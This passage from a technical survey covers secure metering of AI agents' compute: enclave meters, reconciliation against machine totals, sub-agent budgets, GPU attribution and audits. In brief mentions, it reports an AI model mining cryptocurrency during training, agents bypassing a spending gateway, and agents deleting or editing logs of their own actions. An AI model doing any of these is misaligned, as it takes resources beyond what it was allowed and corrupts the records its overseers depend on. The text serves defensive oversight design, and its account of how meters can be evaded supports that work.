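An enclave cannot rely on the machine's clock, because the operating system can alter the clock or pause the enclave without its code detecting this. S-FaaS therefore runs two threads in the enclave, one for the customer's function and one that counts short, equal ticks while the function runs. If the operating system interrupts the function, a processor feature cancels the current tick. The count can be slightly low but never too high, so the provider cannot inflate it.

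The customer might also cheat, so S-FaaS runs the function in a restricted interpreter that keeps it away from the meter. It measures memory as an integral over the running time:

M = ∫ m(t) dt

Here m(t) is the memory the function holds at time t. A function that holds 200 MB for 3 ticks and 50 MB for 7 has a total of 950 megabyte-ticks, an average of 95 MB and a peak of 200 MB. S-FaaS updates the peak whenever memory use changes, so it records bursts that once-a-second readings would miss.

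Alder and colleagues tested the meter on functions whose resource use they could predict. Measured time rose in proportion to the work, and the network count was exact. Very short ticks made the meter undercount, because it spent more of its time between ticks. On five JavaScript benchmarks, metering made the functions 5.3% slower, or 6.3% with encryption and a signed receipt. The comparison runs also used an enclave, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the enclave itself.

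They also leave out the hardware thread that the tick counter occupies. Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019) object in *AccTEE* that S-FaaS therefore uses twice the processor resources. Alder and colleagues had expected the loss of the thread to matter little in practice, because some cloud providers already turn off the second thread of each core and several enclave defences need control of it.

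S-FaaS has a more serious limit for quota enforcement because it assumes the provider never wants to undercount usage. That is reasonable when the provider bills for usage. But if a regulator or customer has capped how much computing an operator's agents may use, the operator gains from undercounting, and S-FaaS does not protect against that.

### Counting instructions instead of time

AccTEE counts instructions instead of relying on a clock. The customer's program is first translated into WebAssembly, a format that runs on many kinds of processor. A tool then inserts code that adds to a counter as the program runs. The program's own instructions cannot change this counter, and an enclave protects it from the provider.

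The same task with the same input gives the same count on any machine if the program is deterministic. The charge therefore does not rise when other programs on the machine slow the task down, whereas it would under billing by running time.

A plain count treats all instructions alike, so AccTEE weights each type by the processor cycles it needs. For example, a program that runs 1,000 instructions with a weight of 5 has a total of 5,000. If 100 of those instructions had a weight of 50 instead, the total would be 9,500. Memory access is harder to weight. In tests by Goltzsche and colleagues, reading or writing at random locations took up to 1,700 times as many cycles as working through memory in order, and nobody can know a program's access pattern in advance.

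AccTEE can reduce the slowdown from counting by updating the counter less often, for example once after a simple loop instead of on every pass. With these optimisations, counting added 4% to running time on average across 29 computing benchmarks, and at most 10% in any test. Without them, counting slowed an image-classification program by 34%. The enclave slowed the benchmarks far more. Even without counting, they took 2.1 times as long on average inside it as they did as ordinary programs, mainly because some needed more than the 93 MB of protected memory available on that generation of hardware.

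Goltzsche and colleagues planned a separate enclave for the tool that inserts AccTEE's counting code, so that both sides could trust it, but did not build one. The meter also records how many bytes a program sends and receives but not the processor time the operating system spends handling them, so that work would go uncharged.

VeriCount, by Tople and colleagues, adds accounting code to container applications that run in enclaves. It slowed them by 3.62% and added only 542 lines of code that both the provider and the customer must trust. Goltzsche and colleagues argue that it misuses SGX's clock, because the provider can delay the clock's readings and make a program seem to have run longer.

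| System | What it measures | Where the meter runs | What both sides must trust | Slowdown from metering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Processor share and memory of each virtual machine | Below the hypervisor | The hardware, its firmware and the provider as a company | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| S-FaaS | Time, memory and network bytes of each function call | In an enclave, beside the function | Intel's hardware and attestation service, the meter and the interpreter | 5.3% to 6.3%, plus a hardware thread |
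| AccTEE | Instructions, memory and bytes in and out | Inside the program, in an enclave | Intel's hardware and attestation service, the counting code and the WebAssembly software | 4% on average |
| VeriCount | Use by container applications | In the application's enclave | Intel's hardware and clock, and the accounting code | 3.62% |

The slowdowns come from different workloads and hardware, so they do not rank the systems.

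### Why an attested count does not identify an agent

Attestation can prove which code produced a count, but many agents can run the same code. By default, all worker enclaves in S-FaaS have the same fingerprint, because any of them may run any customer's function. If two agents run the same test suite, a verifier cannot tell them apart by their attested fingerprints.

S-FaaS lets each function attach a tag to its measurement, such as a fingerprint of the caller's access token. The function's owner can then check that every charge matches a real request, which stops the provider from billing for runs nobody requested. An operator could use the same tag to record an agent instance's number. But the meter signs whatever tag it receives, so a trusted harness should supply the number and the agent should have no way to change it.

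Even a correct tag does not show what the work was for. When Alibaba's ROME model mined cryptocurrency during training, an attested meter would have accurately counted the mining along with the training. The investigators would still have needed the logs of the agent's tool calls to tell the two apart.

The tests also used much simpler programs than agents run. S-FaaS ran JavaScript functions, and AccTEE needs programs that can be compiled to WebAssembly. A coding agent starts compilers, package managers and test suites, so protecting the whole virtual machine would suit its work better. Goltzsche and colleagues mention AMD's SEV, which protects whole virtual machines, as an alternative to SGX.

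### Reconciling the agents' totals with the machine's

Operators can check their accounts without special hardware by comparing the agents' charges with an independent total. Suppose a machine's meter shows 100 CPU-hours for a day. The operator has charged 88 to agents and knows that the host's own services used 7:

unexplained use = machine total − agents' charges − known overhead = 100 − 88 − 7 = 5

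The 5 CPU-hours left unaccounted for could have several causes. The kernel may have spent them handling network traffic, an agent may have run a program outside its control group, or a log may have been lost. The estimate of overhead may also be wrong. If the true overhead could be anywhere from 5 to 9 CPU-hours, the remainder is between 3 and 7. If the overhead could be as high as 12, there may be no missing usage.

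The timing of the remainder can help the operator find its cause. A remainder that is about the same every hour suggests that the operator has underestimated the overhead. If 4 of the 5 CPU-hours fall between 2 and 3 am, the operator should find out what was running then. Sharing the 5 CPU-hours among the agents in proportion to their charges would make the totals match, but it would also hide the problem and charge agents that may have had nothing to do with it.

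The remainder can be zero even when individual agents' totals are wrong. Suppose agent A used 50 CPU-hours and agent B used 38, but the records show 40 for A and 48 for B. Both pairs add up to 88, so the comparison cannot detect that 10 CPU-hours of A's work were recorded under B. Missing use can also cancel out use that the operator has counted twice. To look for such errors, the operator can run a job of known size as one agent and check that only that agent's total rises, and by the right amount.

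The machine's total should come from a different meter than the agents' charges. If both come from the same kernel counters, work the kernel fails to count is missing from both, and the remainder looks smaller than it is. On a virtual machine, the host's figure is a better check because the agents' programs cannot normally alter it.

Operators also have to decide how large a remainder to investigate. An operator who ignores remainders below 5 CPU-hours a day lets an evader use nearly that much unnoticed. Recording small remainders helps, since a steady rise can matter even when no single day looks unusual.

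### What robust accounting needs

The failures in earlier sections point to six requirements. Products already meet some of them, at least in part.

| Requirement | Failure that it addresses | In deployed products | In prototypes or proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for every agent instance | Ten agents share one key, and nobody can divide the bill | Yes, if the operator issues one to each running copy | Identifiers that work across providers |
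| Inheritance by sub-agents | A sub-agent's use cannot be traced to a task or person | Partly, since new processes join their parent's control group | Signed records of which agent started which |
| Meters and logs outside the agent's control | An agent deletes or edits the only record of its actions | Yes, in provider meters, host counters and remote logs | Attested meters that the customer can check |
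| Charging of indirect work | The kernel charges one container for another's network traffic | Partly, as with delayed disk writes on some filesystems | Iron for containers and VASE for virtual machines |
| Reconciliation against physical totals | An agent reaches a paid service without passing through the gateway | The figures exist, but the operator has to compare them | Meters below the hypervisor, which supply an independent total |
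| Limits that stop use in time | A budget alert arrives after the money has gone | Yes, in control groups and hard spending limits | Limits for each tool call |

A SPIFFE credential can meet the identity requirement only if each running copy of an agent has its own name. That name also has to appear in the resource records, which often identify machines instead. For example, EGI's *Cloud Accounting* defines a record that computing sites must send to a central repository. The record identifies each virtual machine and its site, so an operator would need another record to connect the machine to an agent.

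To handle inheritance, the operator needs both an own total for each agent, which covers only that agent's work, and a family total, which also includes its sub-agents' work. If a parent used 4 CPU-hours and its three sub-agents used 6, 80 and 10, the parent's own total is 4 and its family total is 100. The operator can use the family total to enforce a task's budget, but should compare only the sum of the own totals with the machine's meter, because adding family totals would count the sub-agents' work twice.

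To stop use in time, a limit has to count the possible cost of work in progress. Suppose an agent family may spend $50, has already spent $42 and has a call running that could cost up to $5. The gateway should refuse another call that could cost $4, because the total might reach $51. A gateway that counted only completed spending would allow that call. If the running call ends up costing only $2, the gateway can release the other $3 and allow the new call.

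No public system appears to meet all six requirements and trace a person's request through every sub-agent to the kernel's counters and the provider's bill. An operator can come fairly close for processor time and memory by giving each agent instance its own virtual machine and credential, sending logs to another machine and checking the totals daily. The largest remaining gap would be attributing the work that shared services do for several agents.

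### Accounting for GPUs

GPU accounting is less developed. Linux still lacks a controller for GPU computing time, and HRA, S-FaaS and AccTEE do not measure GPU use.

The most dependable method available now is to give one agent a whole GPU and record when the agent had it. This is expensive if the GPU is often idle, and the record does not show what the agent did with the GPU.

GPU time is harder to attribute when several agents share a model server, because the server often processes their requests together in a batch. Suppose a batch takes 2 seconds of GPU time and contains 600 tokens for agent A, 300 for B and 100 for C. Dividing the time in proportion to tokens assigns them 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 seconds. But removing C's request might have saved almost no time, and running it alone might have taken a full second. The server can record the tokens accurately, and an attested GPU meter would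 make the 2-second total more trustworthy, but the operator would still have to choose how to divide that time among the agents.

### Overhead, privacy and shared work

The overhead of metering itself seems low enough for most uses. The enclave, the extra hardware thread and the work of adapting programs are larger burdens. An operator who owns the machines and trusts the administrators gains little from attested meters, since ordinary host counters are already outside the agents' control. Attested meters make more sense where the customer and provider have good reason to doubt each other, or where a mistaken charge would do serious harm.

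Detailed records, such as a list of tool calls with exact times and memory use, may reveal that a company is testing a new product or that a lawyer is searching a particular set of files. Enclaves can help by giving the provider a trustworthy usage total without revealing the customer's data. Alder and colleagues promise this only for functions whose steps and memory use don't depend on their input, since an observer might otherwise learn something about the data from the function's behavior.

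Reconciliation creates a privacy problem on machines that several customers share, because a customer would need to see the other customers' use to check that all the charges add up to the machine's total. An outside auditor could make the comparison and publish only any difference between the charges and the total. The operator could also keep detailed logs for a limited time and open them only in a dispute.

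Some work, such as the host's health checks, has no single cause, and better meters cannot trace it to one. An operator who keeps a separate account for this work should publish the rule for recovering its cost, so that customers can check how much of what they pay goes toward it.

### When nobody trusts the operator

An operator may itself have a reason to hide use, such as staying under a legal or contractual limit on computing. Attestation covers only work that passes through the attested meter, so it cannot show that the operator has no other machines or ran nothing outside the enclave. An auditor needs totals from another source, such as a cloud provider's bill, an electricity meter or a site inspection.

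*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes a metering system for computers spread across many city buildings. It treats existing meters as sufficient for a central cloud run by one operator. In an open network, according to the paper, metering without continuing spot checks becomes "self-reported data".

Spot checks are better at finding widespread cheating than rare cheating. If an operator has falsified 5% of its records and an auditor examines 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, the chance is about 6%. The auditor also needs a way to find the true figure for each record, for instance by submitting jobs of known size. Those jobs have to look like ordinary ones, or the operator could report them honestly and falsify the rest.
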